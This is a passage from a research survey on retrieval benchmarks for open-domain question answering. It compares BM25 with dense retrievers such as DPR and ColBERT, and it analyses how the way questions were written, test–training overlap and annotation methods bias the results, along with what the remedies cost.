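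Five datasets are weak evidence for that conclusion, because they also differ in other ways. Questions average 20.2 tokens in TriviaQA and 12.5 in Natural Questions, according to *Generation-Augmented Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* (2020), and longer questions give BM25 more words to match. The amount of training data is a less likely explanation, because ORQA had its largest lead on WebQuestions, which has few training questions, and trailed on TriviaQA, which has many.

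ORQA also relied partly on shared words. The program normally deleted the chosen sentence from its passage 90% of the time. When it always deleted the sentence, the retriever could not learn that exact matches are useful, and ORQA's score on the Natural Questions development set fell by almost 10 points. When it never deleted the sentence, the score fell by 6 points, to about the level of BM25.

### Why SQuAD's gap is so large

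BM25 beat ORQA by 13 points on SQuAD's test set, apparently the strongest evidence for Lee and colleagues' conclusion, but by only 1.6 points on its development set (28.1 to 26.5). On each of the other four datasets, the gap between the two systems changed by at most a point from the development set to the test set.

SQuAD's questions come from only 536 articles, about 200 questions per article. Lee and colleagues took their development questions at random from the original training set, so nearly all of them share an article with many training questions. The test questions are SQuAD's original development set, which covers different articles. A retriever can therefore learn where SQuAD's training answers tend to be and do well on the development questions without getting better at search. Lee and colleagues attribute ORQA's drop in accuracy from development to test to this overlap in articles,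 and advise against using SQuAD to train or test systems that learn to search.

ORQA's score fell by 6.3 points and BM25's rose by 5.1, so ORQA's drop accounts for only about half of the change in the gap. The test questions have at least three reference answers each, while training questions have only one, so exact match was probably more lenient on the test set. If this raised ORQA's score too, the unfamiliar articles lowered it by more than 6.3 points.

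ORQA's vectors, with only 128 numbers per passage, may also have lost details that BM25 kept. In *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026), a Greek retriever beat BM25 by 0.066 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with 512 numbers per passage, but fell below it with 128. That retriever's vectors were shortened from longer ones, so a system built around 128 numbers may not have the same limit.

### Dense Passage Retrieval beats BM25 on TriviaQA

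In 2020, Karpukhin and colleagues tested Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), which represents each passage with 768 numbers. They skipped the training on deleted sentences and trained both the question and passage networks directly on questions paired with right and wrong passages. Some of the wrong passages were top BM25 results that shared many words with the question but did not contain the answer. Adding one such passage per question raised top-20 accuracy on the Natural Questions development set from 73.0% to 78.0%.

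The table compares BM25 with DPR trained separately on each dataset.

| Dataset | BM25, top 20 | DPR, top 20 | BM25, exact match | DPR, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59.1 | 78.4 | 32.6 | 41.5 |
| WebQuestions | 55.0 | 73.2 | 29.9 | 34.6 |
| CuratedTREC | 70.9 | 79.8 | 24.9 | 25.9 |
| TriviaQA | 66.9 | 79.4 | 52.4 | 56.8 |
| SQuAD | 68.8 | 63.2 | 38.1 | 29.8 |

DPR won on four datasets, including TriviaQA, although its lead in exact match on CuratedTREC is too small to mean much with 694 questions. TriviaQA's question writers knew the answers, so DPR's win there shows that writers' knowledge alone doesn't determine whether BM25 or a dense retriever does better. The 2019 result on TriviaQA was due at least partly to ORQA itself. DPR differed from ORQA in its vectors, training and passage length, so it is hard to tell which improvement mattered most.

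SQuAD remained the exception. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest two reasons for this: its questions share many words with their passages, and its training examples come from too few articles. They also trained a version of DPR on the other four datasets combined, so SQuAD's narrow range of articles could not distort its training. This version did even worse on SQuAD, with a top-20 accuracy of 51.6%, so the narrow range of articles can't be the whole explanation.

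Unfamiliar questions may also have held this version back, but DPR coped well with unfamiliar questions from users. Trained on Natural Questions alone, it still beat BM25 by about 15 points on both WebQuestions and CuratedTREC. SQuAD's borrowed wording is therefore a plausible cause of the difference, though its questions are also unusual in other ways, such as depending on a paragraph the system doesn't receive.

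### A stronger BM25 changes the result again

*A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2021) tested the published DPR models with different search software. DPR's scores hardly changed, but BM25 scored higher than in Karpukhin and colleagues' runs on every dataset. Ma, Sun and colleagues could not find out why, because the code for the original BM25 runs was not public. The table shows top-20 accuracy, and its DPR scores are for the version trained on four datasets.

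| Dataset | BM25, original | BM25, replication | DPR, replication | BM25 and DPR combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59.1 | 62.9 | 79.5 | 82.6 |
| WebQuestions | 55.0 | 62.4 | 75.0 | 77.1 |
| CuratedTREC | 70.9 | 80.7 | 88.8 | 90.1 |
| TriviaQA | 66.9 | 76.4 | 78.9 | 82.6 |
| SQuAD | 68.8 | 71.1 | 52.0 | 75.1 |

DPR's lead over BM25 shrank from 11.9 points to 2.5 on TriviaQA, but only from 20.3 to 16.6 on Natural Questions. This supports a weaker form of Lee and colleagues' argument. Hints from question writers who know the answer seem to help BM25 catch up with a dense retriever, though not always overtake it.

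When Ma and colleagues passed the retrieved passages to a reader, BM25 had a higher exact match score than DPR on TriviaQA, 58.8 against 57.5. A better method for choosing among the reader's answers widened the lead to 61.6 against 59.5. *Generation-Augmented Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* reports a similar result, 60.1 for BM25 against 57.9 for DPR, though BM25's reader received more passages. On Natural Questions, DPR stayed ahead in both studies.

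The top-scoring system on TriviaQA changed twice in two years, and it also depends on whether researchers score the retriever or the final answer. One likely reason is that top-20 accuracy counts a passage as correct if it contains any of TriviaQA's many accepted aliases, even by chance. A passage that BM25 ranks highly also tends to match several of the question's clues, which may make it more useful to the reader model.

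BM25 and DPR find different passages. When their top 20 results for a Natural Questions query are pooled, about 6% of the passages appear in both lists. This helps explain why adding their scores together worked better than either retriever alone on all five datasets. The original DPR experiments, which used the weaker BM25, had found little benefit from combining them. Ma and colleagues tuned the weight of BM25's score separately for each dataset. With raw scores, the best weight was between 0.3 and 0.7 on four datasets and 28 on SQuAD. The combined system for SQuAD therefore relied almost entirely on BM25, but still gained about four points from DPR.

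Weak baselines remain a problem. *The Fusion Tax* (2026) compared a common Python version of BM25 with the standard implementation on seven search collections. The Python version scored between 0.01 and 0.20 lower on nDCG@10. On a COVID-19 collection, it scored 0.459, while the standard implementation scored 0.656. A gap that large can easily determine whether a new retriever appears to beat BM25.

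### A learned retriever that wins on SQuAD

DPR has to compress a passage into one vector before it sees the question. ColBERT, another learned retriever, keeps a vector for every word. For each word in the question, it finds the most similar word in the passage, and then it adds up the similarities:

$$S(q,p)=\sum_i \max_j E_{q_i}\cdot E_{p_j}^{\top}$$

Here $E_{q_i}$ is the vector for the $i$-th word of the question and $E_{p_j}$ is the vector for the $j$-th word of the passage. An exact word match can score highly, as with BM25, but so can a synonym.

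*Relevance-guided Supervision for OpenQA with ColBERT* (2020) tested this method on three of the datasets. After three rounds of training, it reached a top-20 accuracy of 83.7% on SQuAD, compared with 71.4% for BM25. It also beat BM25 on Natural Questions (85.3% against 64.0%) and TriviaQA (85.6% against 77.3%). A version trained only on MS MARCO's search queries, and never on SQuAD's questions, still beat BM25 on SQuAD, with 76.5%.

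SQuAD doesn't favour BM25 over every learned retriever. Its questions contain exact words and phrases that a single vector tends to lose, but both BM25 and ColBERT keep them. The bias changes whether BM25 or DPR scores higher, but a system that can use both exact words and meaning may score best however the questions are worded.

### Repeated questions

Dense retrievers might also beat BM25 because their training data contains rephrased test questions. Lewis and colleagues compared 1,000 test questions from each of Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions with similar training questions. They counted a test question as repeated if a training question had the same meaning and answer. For example, the Natural Questions test set contains "who plays max voice in a goofy movie", and the training set contains "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

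About a third of the test questions in Natural Questions (32.5%) and TriviaQA (33.6%) had near-duplicates in the training data, compared with 27.5% in WebQuestions. The answers to 63.6% of test questions in Natural Questions and 71.7% in TriviaQA also appeared in the training data. The builders split all three datasets at random, which put near-duplicates in both the training and test sets.

Lewis and colleagues then split the exact match scores of several systems on Natural Questions. RAG and FiD use DPR's retriever but write an answer instead of copying one from a passage. T5-11B answers from memory, without searching. The last system in the table finds the most similar training question and returns its answer.

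| System | All questions | Repeated question | New question, familiar answer | New question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| Nearest training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The ranking depends heavily on the kind of question. T5-11B did best on repeated questions but worse than all three search systems on the others. Looking up the nearest training question worked as well as DPR on repeated questions but got every question with a new answer wrong. It still scored 26.7 overall, close to the 26.5 that Lee and colleagues reported for BM25 with a reader, a system that searched all of Wikipedia.

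Repetition can't explain why BM25 does relatively better on TriviaQA than on Natural Questions, since both have almost the same share of repeated questions. It could still exaggerate DPR's lead within each dataset because DPR, unlike BM25, trains on the questions. *Generation-Augmented Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* compares the two retrievers on Natural Questions using the same groups. In top-100 accuracy, DPR led BM25 by 12.0 points on repeated questions and by 6.2 points on questions where neither the question nor the answer was in the training data. Repetition therefore inflates DPR's lead considerably but doesn't account for all of it.

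*Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering* (Liu, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) separated new questions into those that mention a person, work or other entity absent from the training questions and those that combine familiar entities and question forms in a new way. DPR's top-20 accuracy was 89.5% on repeated questions and about 75% on both kinds of new question. The complete systems that searched for evidence usually had more trouble with new combinations than with new entities. DPR with its own reader scored 25.9 on new combinations and 33.8 on new entities.

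### Simple questions about obscure people

DPR's results also depend on what a question is about. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) used 24 templates to turn facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, into questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" The table gives top-20 accuracy for BM25 and for DPR trained on Natural Questions.

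| Questions | BM25 | DPR |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 64.4 | 80.1 |
| All 24 templates (average) | 72.0 | 49.7 |
| What is the capital of …? | 90.6 | 77.3 |
| Who is … married to? | 89.7 | 35.6 |
| Where was … born? | 75.3 | 25.4 |

These results count against the idea that BM25 wins when the asker knows the answer. Someone who didn't know where Arve Furset was born could ask exactly this question, and it contains no hints about the answer. BM25 still easily finds passages about Furset because the name is rare.

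DPR did well on the most common entities and much worse on rare ones, while BM25's accuracy varied less. DPR was also better on entities that appear in the training questions of Natural Questions than on random ones. The selection rules for Natural Questions favour popular subjects, so some of DPR's lead there may come from this popularity and not from the vague wording of users' questions. Sciavolino and colleagues did not compare how common the entities in Natural Questions and TriviaQA are, so their results don't show how much of the difference between those two datasets is due to popularity.

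However, questions about popular entities aren't always easier. Among questions that recombine familiar parts, Liu and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between entity frequency and system accuracy. A well-known person appears in many passages, most of them irrelevant to any one question.

Training on the right kind of question removed most of DPR's disadvantage. Sciavolino and colleagues trained it on up to 8,000 birthplace questions whose facts shared no words with those in the test. Its accuracy on birthplaces rose from 25.4% to about 74%, nearly as high as BM25's. The same training cut its accuracy on Natural Questions from 80.1% to 62.8%, below BM25's 64.4%, so the ranking of the two systems on that test reversed without any change to DPR's design. A dense retriever's rank depends as much on how well its training questions match the test as on how people wrote the test.

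Dense retrievers can also learn to represent names better. *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021) describes one that learned to imitate BM25's rankings. On Sciavolino and colleagues' questions, it reached 68.4% without further training, compared with 56.6% for DPR and 70.8% for BM25. By 2025, the problem had largely disappeared for some general-purpose retrievers. In *Dynamic Injection of Entity Knowledge into Dense Retrievers* (2025), Yamada, Ri and colleagues report 72.4% for e5-base and 71.2% for BM25. Their retriever, which adds a stored vector for each entity in a question, reached 76.8%.

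### What happens when researchers change the wording?

Datasets always differ in more than question wording, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. A better test changes only the wording and keeps the information need the same. The query expansion method in *Generation-Augmented Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* comes close to this. From the question, a language model generates a possible answer, a sentence that might contain that answer, and the title of a likely article. BM25 then searches with the question and the generated text.

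For "when did bat out of hell get released?", the model wrote a sentence that described the record as Meat Loaf's album and gave its release date. Such text supplies words that the user left out but the evidence passage probably contains. It can help even if the guessed answer is wrong. For example, the model gave the wrong name for Wonder Woman's mother but a suitable article title.

On Natural Questions, the extra text raised BM25's top-20 accuracy from 62.9% to 74.4%. On TriviaQA, it raised accuracy only from 77.3% to 80.4%, about level with DPR's 80.2%. This difference is consistent with users' questions lacking useful words that quiz writers already include. But BM25 had less room to improve on TriviaQA, and the language model had been trained on each benchmark's training questions, so part of the gain probably came from answers the model had memorized.

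*Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in code search. The task was to find the files that a programmer edited, given a description of the change. One change concerned a function in pandas, a Python library. When the description was rewritten to state the function's behaviour in the code's terms, BM25 ranked the right file first and a dense retriever ranked it seventh. With the programmer's original title, the dense retriever ranked the file first and BM25 ranked it eighth, because the words "DOC" and "docs" in the title made BM25 favour documentation files.

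On one set of Python tasks, the dense retriever led BM25 by 0.121 on nDCG@10 when both searched short pieces of each file, but by only 0.034 when BM25 searched whole files. For descriptions in programmers' own words, the dense retriever still led by 0.059 to 0.125. When a language model added likely names from the code to the queries, BM25 scored higher than the dense retriever on all four sets of Python tasks, though only one of these leads was clearly larger than chance. Xue and colleagues also found that neither trained classifiers nor language models could reliably predict which retriever would do better on a given query. Combining the two rankings worked better than choosing between them.

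*What the Query Remembers* (2026) supports the same explanation with Arabic poetry. It tested ten retrievers and compared how well shared words and vector similarity between a query and a poem predicted retrieval success. On one of its datasets, shared words were the better predictor only for BM25. More capable dense retrievers depended less on shared words on that dataset, but this trend rests on nine systems and did not appear on a second dataset.

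### Where BM25 stands in 2025 and 2026

Newer dense retrievers still outperform BM25 on the main benchmarks. Yamada and colleagues report a top-20 accuracy of 86.2% on Natural Questions and 81.4% on TriviaQA for e5-base. They list BM25 at 59.1% and 66.9%, the same figures as in the original DPR experiments. Against the stronger BM25 from Ma and colleagues' replication, e5-base's lead would be 5.0 points instead of 14.5 on TriviaQA, but still about 23 points on Natural Questions. *Rankify* (2025) reran many retrievers with one toolkit and found that the best dense retriever ranked a passage with the answer first for 50.2% of Natural Questions queries, compared with 23.5% for BM25.

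BM25 can still win by a wide margin on other material. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on a fictional company's documents, such as emails, chats and support tickets. All the systems used the same language model to write answers. As the collection grew from 1,144 to 511,959 documents, BM25's score on the same 500 questions fell from 74.7 to 50.5, and the dense retriever's fell from 58.1 to 29.9.

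How the benchmark's builders wrote the questions probably contributed to this result. They produced some directly from the documents and others with a program that explored the collection, so the questions contain precise terms from the text. The collection also includes documents on the right topic with the wrong date, version or decision, which resemble the right document in meaning but may differ in exact words. Wang and colleagues reworded about 150 questions to check the effect. With the smallest collection, BM25 scored 63.9 on the reworded questions and the dense retriever scored 51.8, a lead of 12.1 points for BM25. Its lead on all 500 original questions was 16.6 points, so the exact wording may have helped BM25 but was not the only reason it led. The dense retriever was also fairly small, with 0.6 billion parameters.

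### Language models with and without search

Language models can answer many benchmark questions without a retriever, but how well they do depends on the type of question. *Generation-Augmented Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* compares GPT-3's 2020 scores without retrieval with those of a BM25 system that used expanded queries. GPT-3 scored 29.9 on Natural Questions, 11.9 points below the BM25 system, and 71.2 on one of TriviaQA's test sets, only 3.6 points below. The gap may be smaller on TriviaQA because clear clues in the questions make facts easier to recall and long lists of accepted answers make it easier to get credit for them.

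By 2023, search made little difference on either benchmark for the strongest models. In the human judgements that Wang, Cheng and colleagues collected, ChatGPT with GPT-4 scored about the same on both as Bing Chat, which could search the web. But search made a large difference on SimpleQA Verified, whose builders preferred questions that models got wrong. How much search appears to matter therefore depends greatly on how the builders chose the questions.

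A model that scores well on Natural Questions or TriviaQA without search may have learned the answers from ordinary text or from a copy of the benchmark, since both benchmarks have been public for years. The score doesn't show which. Testing on newer material can help, but the results aren't always clear. In Xue and colleagues' code search, the dense retriever's lead over BM25 was 0.125 on changes from 2022, 0.089 on changes from 2023 and 0.059 on changes from 2026, which were made after the retriever's training had ended. This decline would fit a retriever that had memorised older code, but the lead was smallest, at 0.034, on another set of old changes, and the four sets contain different tasks.

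The fictional company avoids this problem, since no model can have been trained on its documents. The search method made a large difference on these documents, even for a language model that could search repeatedly. On 150 questions with the full collection, an agent that browsed folders and searched for exact strings scored 36.9, while BM25 with a single search scored 54.8. When Wang and colleagues gave the same agent BM25 as its search tool, its score rose to 69.4.

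## Why are these biases hard to remove at scale?

Removing one of these biases tends to introduce another. If the question writer knows the answer, the question tends to contain hints. If the writer doesn't know it, someone else has to find it, usually with a search engine.

Having experts answer real questions may avoid both biases, because the asker doesn't know the answer and the expert may not need a search tool. On the forum that CREPE draws on, people often explain things they already know to strangers, and in the Chinese medical benchmarks a doctor replied to each patient. This works when one kind of expert can handle thousands of questions. Natural Questions covers topics from railroads in the 1800s to weddings in television series, so it would have needed many kinds of experts. Experts also tend to reply in paragraphs, which exact match can't score.

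Lee and colleagues found it unclear how to collect "a truly unbiased dataset without impractical costs". They did not estimate those costs. Other researchers have tried several partial remedies.

### Hiding the text from the question writer

For TyDi QA, Clark and colleagues used the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article only as a prompt to give question writers ideas. Someone who read "Apple is a fruit" might ask what disease Steve Jobs died of. In a sample of 100 questions, each shared one or two words with its prompt, and no prompt contained the answer.

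Clark and colleagues then searched Google for each question, restricted the search to Wikipedia in the right language, and kept the top article. An annotator looked in that article for a passage with the answer, then for the shortest adequate answer within the passage. Many questions entered the dataset with no answer in their article. Clark and colleagues write that the share was 46% to 82%, but their own statistics by language range from 24% in Arabic to 76% in Kiswahili.

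Some questions labeled "no answer" did have answers. In some cases Google supplied the wrong article, and in others annotators overlooked the answer in the right one. Linguists who rechecked a sample of Finnish and Russian questions found that 15% of the "no answer" labels were wrong. Three people annotated each test question, which should catch many of these mistakes, but only one annotated each training question.

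The search step also affects the evidence that hiding the text from question writers reduces copying. Clark and colleagues counted shared words only for questions with an answer in the article Google returned. If Google returned the wrong article more often when the right one used different words from the question, the count left out the questions with the least overlap. The true overlap between these writers' questions and the relevant passages may therefore be lower than the reported 0.38 words per English question.

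TyDi QA's question writers don't know the answer and know almost nothing about the evidence, but the method still depends on Google. It is also labor-intensive, requiring 277,000 annotations for 204,000 questions. Natural Questions reduced the noise in one sample by having 25 people annotate each question, but Clark and colleagues considered a very large pool of annotators too expensive in 11 languages.

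*NewsQA* (Trischler, Wang and colleagues, 2016) avoided the search engine by choosing the article in advance. Workers saw the headline and summary points of a CNN article and wrote questions about it, and the researchers rejected questions that reused many of the summary's words. Other workers then read the whole article and highlighted the answer or reported that there was none. For the 43.2% of questions on which they disagreed, a third group chose among their answers. After this step, at least two workers agreed on an answer for 86.0% of the 119,633 questions.

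On average, 2.73 people answered each question and another 2.48 judged each disputed one, so each question took about 3.8 people besides its writer. For most of SQuAD, by contrast, one worker wrote each question and marked its answer in under a minute.

The extra work reduced copying. For each question, Trischler and colleagues picked the sentence that shared the most words with it, giving rare words more weight. This sentence contained the answer for 79.4% of SQuAD questions and 35.4% of NewsQA questions. To check whether the gap arose because news articles are longer, they joined SQuAD paragraphs from the same Wikipedia article until the texts averaged 40 sentences. The method still found the right sentence 71.0% of the time, so length explains only a small part of the difference. Sentences in the joined paragraphs may be somewhat easier to tell apart than those in a single news story,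 because an encyclopedia article changes subject more often.

However, many NewsQA questions make sense only with their article. For example, nobody could answer "When were the findings published?" without knowing which findings. NewsQA is therefore a good remedy for copying in reading comprehension, but its questions would need rewriting before a system could search for the answers.

### Changing the wording

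Dataset builders can also let writers see the passage and train them to avoid its words. For *GermanQuAD and GermanDPR*, Möller, Risch and Pietsch (2021) individually selected annotators, mostly students, and taught them in a two-hour workshop. An expert checked each annotator's first 300 questions and answers, and the group discussed new ones every week. The researchers monitored the overlap between questions and passages, and coached annotators who copied too much.

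GermanQuAD's annotators were also trained to reject questions that depend on a hidden passage, such as "What year did Albert die?", and to accept ones that don't, such as "When did Israel join the OECD?" Both examples come from SQuAD. This training makes GermanQuAD better suited to open-domain use than SQuAD or NewsQA. But close supervision limits the size of a dataset, and GermanQuAD has 13,722 questions, about an eighth as many as SQuAD.

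Möller and colleagues don't report how much overlap remained, but their retrieval test offers indirect evidence. A dense retriever searching 2.8 million German Wikipedia passages ranked the right one in its top ten for 61.0% of questions, compared with 46.5% for BM25. On SQuAD, BM25 had beaten the same kind of retriever.

Less copying could plausibly explain the reversal, but there are other possible reasons. GermanQuAD takes only one passage from each article, so its training questions are more varied than SQuAD's. The retrieval test included only questions with short answers. The question writers also still knew the answers and could add details that a user wouldn't have.

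Rewording questions after they were written made little difference to the accuracy of reader models. Möller and colleagues had annotators rephrase the 1,901 questions that were easiest for a model. In translation, one changed from "Which regions founded the federal state of Canada?" to "From which regions did the federal state of Canada emerge?" A reader model trained with the new versions scored 60.2% on exact match, compared with 60.7% for the originals and 61.5% for both together. The experiment did not test retrieval, where wording matters more. The rewording in this example changed the verb but kept "Canada", the word most useful to a search engine.

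Shinoda and colleagues applied synonym replacement to SQuAD's training questions, and one pass produced about 70,000 new questions at almost no cost. But this method has the same weakness, because most names have no synonyms and the program would usually leave them in place.

Shinoda and colleagues added these questions to the training data and left the test questions alone. A reader can learn from a slightly faulty question, but a synonym that changes the meaning of a test question can make its reference answer wrong. Their method can therefore make a reader less dependent on shared words, but it doesn't remove the bias from the benchmark's score. It also needs existing questions to work on.

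### How much would better evidence cost?

The search tool is the other half of the problem. Rybak and colleagues' timings for PolQA allow a rough estimate of the cost of relying on it less. Suppose a builder has 10,000 questions with known answers, assigns one annotator to each, wants up to five passages per question, and pays $20 an hour (an invented wage, since Rybak and colleagues give none). Free search took 376 seconds per question, and checking five proposed passages took 68 seconds. The last two rows assume that judging any other passage takes the same 13.6 seconds as checking a proposed one.

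| Method | Time per question | Hours for 10,000 questions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check five proposed passages | 68 seconds | 189 | $3,800 |
| Search freely for five passages | 376 seconds | 1,044 | $20,900 |
| Judge 100 passages proposed by several systems | 23 minutes | 3,778 | $75,600 |
| Judge all 7.1 million passages in the collection | 26,800 hours | 268 million | $5.4 billion |

Free search costs more than five times as much as checking, but $20,900 is not impractical for a benchmark that hundreds of researchers may use. At PolQA's success rates, free search would also find evidence for about 9,000 of the 10,000 questions, compared with 7,700 for checking. The real cost could be lower, because PolQA's annotators found only 3.5 passages per question on average. At 75.5 seconds per passage, finding that many for 10,000 questions would take about 725 hours.

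Annotating users' questions would cost more than annotating PolQA's quiz questions, which already had answers, because annotators would also have to work out the answers. Having five people search independently for each question, the number who annotated each test question in Natural Questions, would cost about $104,000.

Training sets are a bigger obstacle. At PolQA's pace, letting annotators search freely for answers to the 307,373 training questions in Natural Questions would take about 32,000 hours and cost $640,000. Having them read a single page per question, at their average of 80 seconds, would take about 6,800 hours. So it is reasonable to use tools for the training data and spend the money on the test questions.

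Lee and colleagues were right that a *truly* unbiased set is impractical to build. Only the method in the last row of the table selects passages without a tool, and it would take one full-time annotator about 15 years per question. A much less biased test set is affordable, but free search still relies on search engines, and none of these methods changes how people wrote the questions.

Researchers who want thorough judgements usually limit the number of questions. *RAVine* (2025) lists test sets from four recent TREC contests, each with between 53 and 86 queries that have relevance labels. The 2024 set has 86 queries, which annotators selected by hand from Bing's logs. *RAVine* dropped two of them because of faulty labels. With the remaining 84, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, compared with one point for 10,000 questions. Judging a small set thoroughly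 reduces the bias from tools but makes it harder to tell similar systems apart.

### Benchmarks from users' questions in 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks can take their questions from search engine and chatbot logs, so nobody has to invent questions that a curious user might ask. But their builders still have to find the answers and decide which questions to keep.

The memory test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* has 2,104 questions chosen to reflect the interests of many users. Some, such as "kevin abstract hometown", read like unedited search queries. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted an answer to each question using search, and the builders kept the question only if a Wikipedia page in the search results supported the draft. Three people then checked each answer against anything they could find on the web. If they corrected a question or answer, another person reviewed the change.

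This benchmark's answers received more checking than those in most older datasets, but the checkers started from Gemini's draft answer. Someone who finds support for a plausible answer may stop looking and miss another that is equally good. The builders also kept only questions on which five open-weight models all disagreed with the draft. Questions with a wrong draft are especially likely to pass that filter, so the benchmark depends heavily on the checkers to catch Gemini's mistakes.

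Gemini models took the first two places in the December 2025 results, with F1 scores of 77.0 and 63.8, ahead of Grok 4 at 60.9. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the answers. The builders found that a panel of judges from three companies produced the same ranking, which makes favouritism in grading unlikely. But we can't tell from that comparison whether Gemini models gained an advantage because Gemini drafted the reference answers.

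Filtering can remove nearly all of a search log. In *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) started with 307,706 Chinese queries and dropped the 56% that no passage in the source dataset fully answered. Keeping only yes/no questions with a verifiable answer left 12,165, or 4% of the original queries. They used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to filter the queries and to label the answers based on the passages.

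Three people reviewed samples of 100 from each stage. They reached a majority verdict on 97% of the answers, but Liu and colleagues don't report how often that verdict matched DeepSeek-R1's label. Liu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1 as one of nine systems. It had the lowest accuracy on the questions it chose to answer, 73.2%, so labelling the data evidently did not give it a decisive advantage.

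Of the questions left after filtering, 69% have the answer "yes". When search engines led to a definite answer, it was right for more than 88% of the "yes" questions but only 32% to 45% of the "no" questions. A filter that kept more "no" questions would therefore have lowered every search engine's score.

Datasets still commonly filter questions by whether an existing tool handled them well. *SearchArt* (2026), which describes training data for search agents, keeps real queries only if users were satisfied with the answers. Like the rule that Google had to return a Wikipedia page, this removes questions that the existing system handled badly. In *GISA* (2026), a benchmark of information-seeking tasks, annotators may search only with Google and must ignore its AI summaries. If they can't find an answer or resolve a conflict between sources, the question goes back for revision. But *GISA* records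 every search and click, so other researchers can see how each answer depended on the tool.

Privacy rules can require removing the wording that makes users' questions valuable. *MiroEval* (2026) tests systems that write research reports, and 65 of its 100 tasks come from patterns in real use. These tasks were rewritten to protect the users, so they preserve what people wanted without their original wording.

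*The Wikidata Query Logs Dataset* (2026) starts from about 860,000 distinct database queries that people sent to Wikidata. Anonymisation had removed comments, replaced text of more than ten characters and renamed variables, so the queries often returned nothing. A language-model agent then repaired the queries and wrote matching questions, so the questions reflect people's interests but not their wording.

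### Asking the users to judge

Another option is to ask users which reply they prefer instead of using reference answers. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes in seven weeks from people who put their own questions to two anonymous chatbots with web search.

Having users vote on replies to their own questions resolves ambiguity that outside annotators can't, because only the person who asked an ambiguous question knows what it meant. But that person usually doesn't know the answer and may be unable to tell which reply is correct. Users preferred replies with more citations, and irrelevant citations were linked to votes almost as strongly as citations that supported the claim (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). In a sample of 100 conversations, experts agreed with the users' choices 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected from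 guessing. Miroyan and colleagues therefore treat the votes as preferences, not as judgements of correctness.

Their data also show that few prompts resemble the older benchmarks. Only 19.3% were factual look-ups, while the rest asked for things like recommendations, analysis or explanations. *WildClaims* (2025) adds that people often need facts without asking for any. In real conversations with ChatGPT, someone may ask for help editing a text and get a reply that makes claims about what a piece of software can do. The study extracted 121,905 factual claims from 7,587 chatbot replies. A collection of plain questions would miss such cases even if its builders had removed every bias in the wording.

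### Reporting scores separately

Researchers who can't remove a bias can still show its effect on a score, for example by reporting separate scores for questions with high and low lexical overlap, as Shinoda and colleagues did using a cutoff of 0.3. Low-overlap questions are so rare in SQuAD that a system that scores 10 points worse on them loses only about half a point overall.

The separate scores also allow a rough correction. On Shinoda and colleagues' development set, the smaller BERT model scored 72.3% on low-overlap questions and 80.7% on the others, or 80.4% overall. If half the questions had low overlap, it would score 76.5%. The 72.3% comes from only about 500 questions, so its margin of error is about four points. Splitting questions by overlap also requires evidence passages, which NQ-open no longer includes, and it can't account for questions the builders discarded.

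Benchmarks that combine questions from different sources can report a score for each source. This is easy with *MiroEval*, which labels every task as derived from users or generated automatically. Source labels would also help with CuratedTREC, which mixes questions from search logs with questions written for a test.

Testing on several datasets with opposite biases is more informative, provided that researchers don't average the results. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, ORQA beat BM25 by an average of 3.8 points across all five datasets, but BM25 led by an average of 3.1 points on Natural Questions and SQuAD alone. The average depends on how many datasets of each kind researchers include. When one system leads on both kinds, as ColBERT did against BM25, the result is much less likely to come from the way people wrote the questions. Biases that all the datasets share, such as a bias toward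 short answers, can still affect it.

The table compares the remedies by their effect on the three properties that Lee and colleagues identified.

| Remedy | Writer knows the answer | Writer knows the evidence | Answer found with a tool | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts (TyDi QA) | removed | nearly removed | remains | many questions without an answer |
| Summaries only (NewsQA) | mostly removed | partly removed | avoided | questions depend on a given article |
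| Training in rewording (GermanQuAD) | remains | remains, probably with less copying | avoided | close supervision, so fewer questions |
| Synonym replacement | remains | remains, with less copying | no change | can change the meaning, so suits training only |
| Free search for evidence | no change | no change | reduced | over five times the cost of checking |
| Judging passages from several systems | no change | no change | reduced | usually fewer than 100 questions |
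| Search logs with answers drafted by a model | removed | removed | remains | filters discard many queries |
| Votes by users (Search Arena) | removed | removed | no reference answer | measures preference, not correctness |
| Scores split by overlap | no change | effect becomes visible | no change | needs labelled evidence |
| Several datasets, reported separately | effect becomes visible | effect becomes visible | partly visible | shared biases stay hidden |
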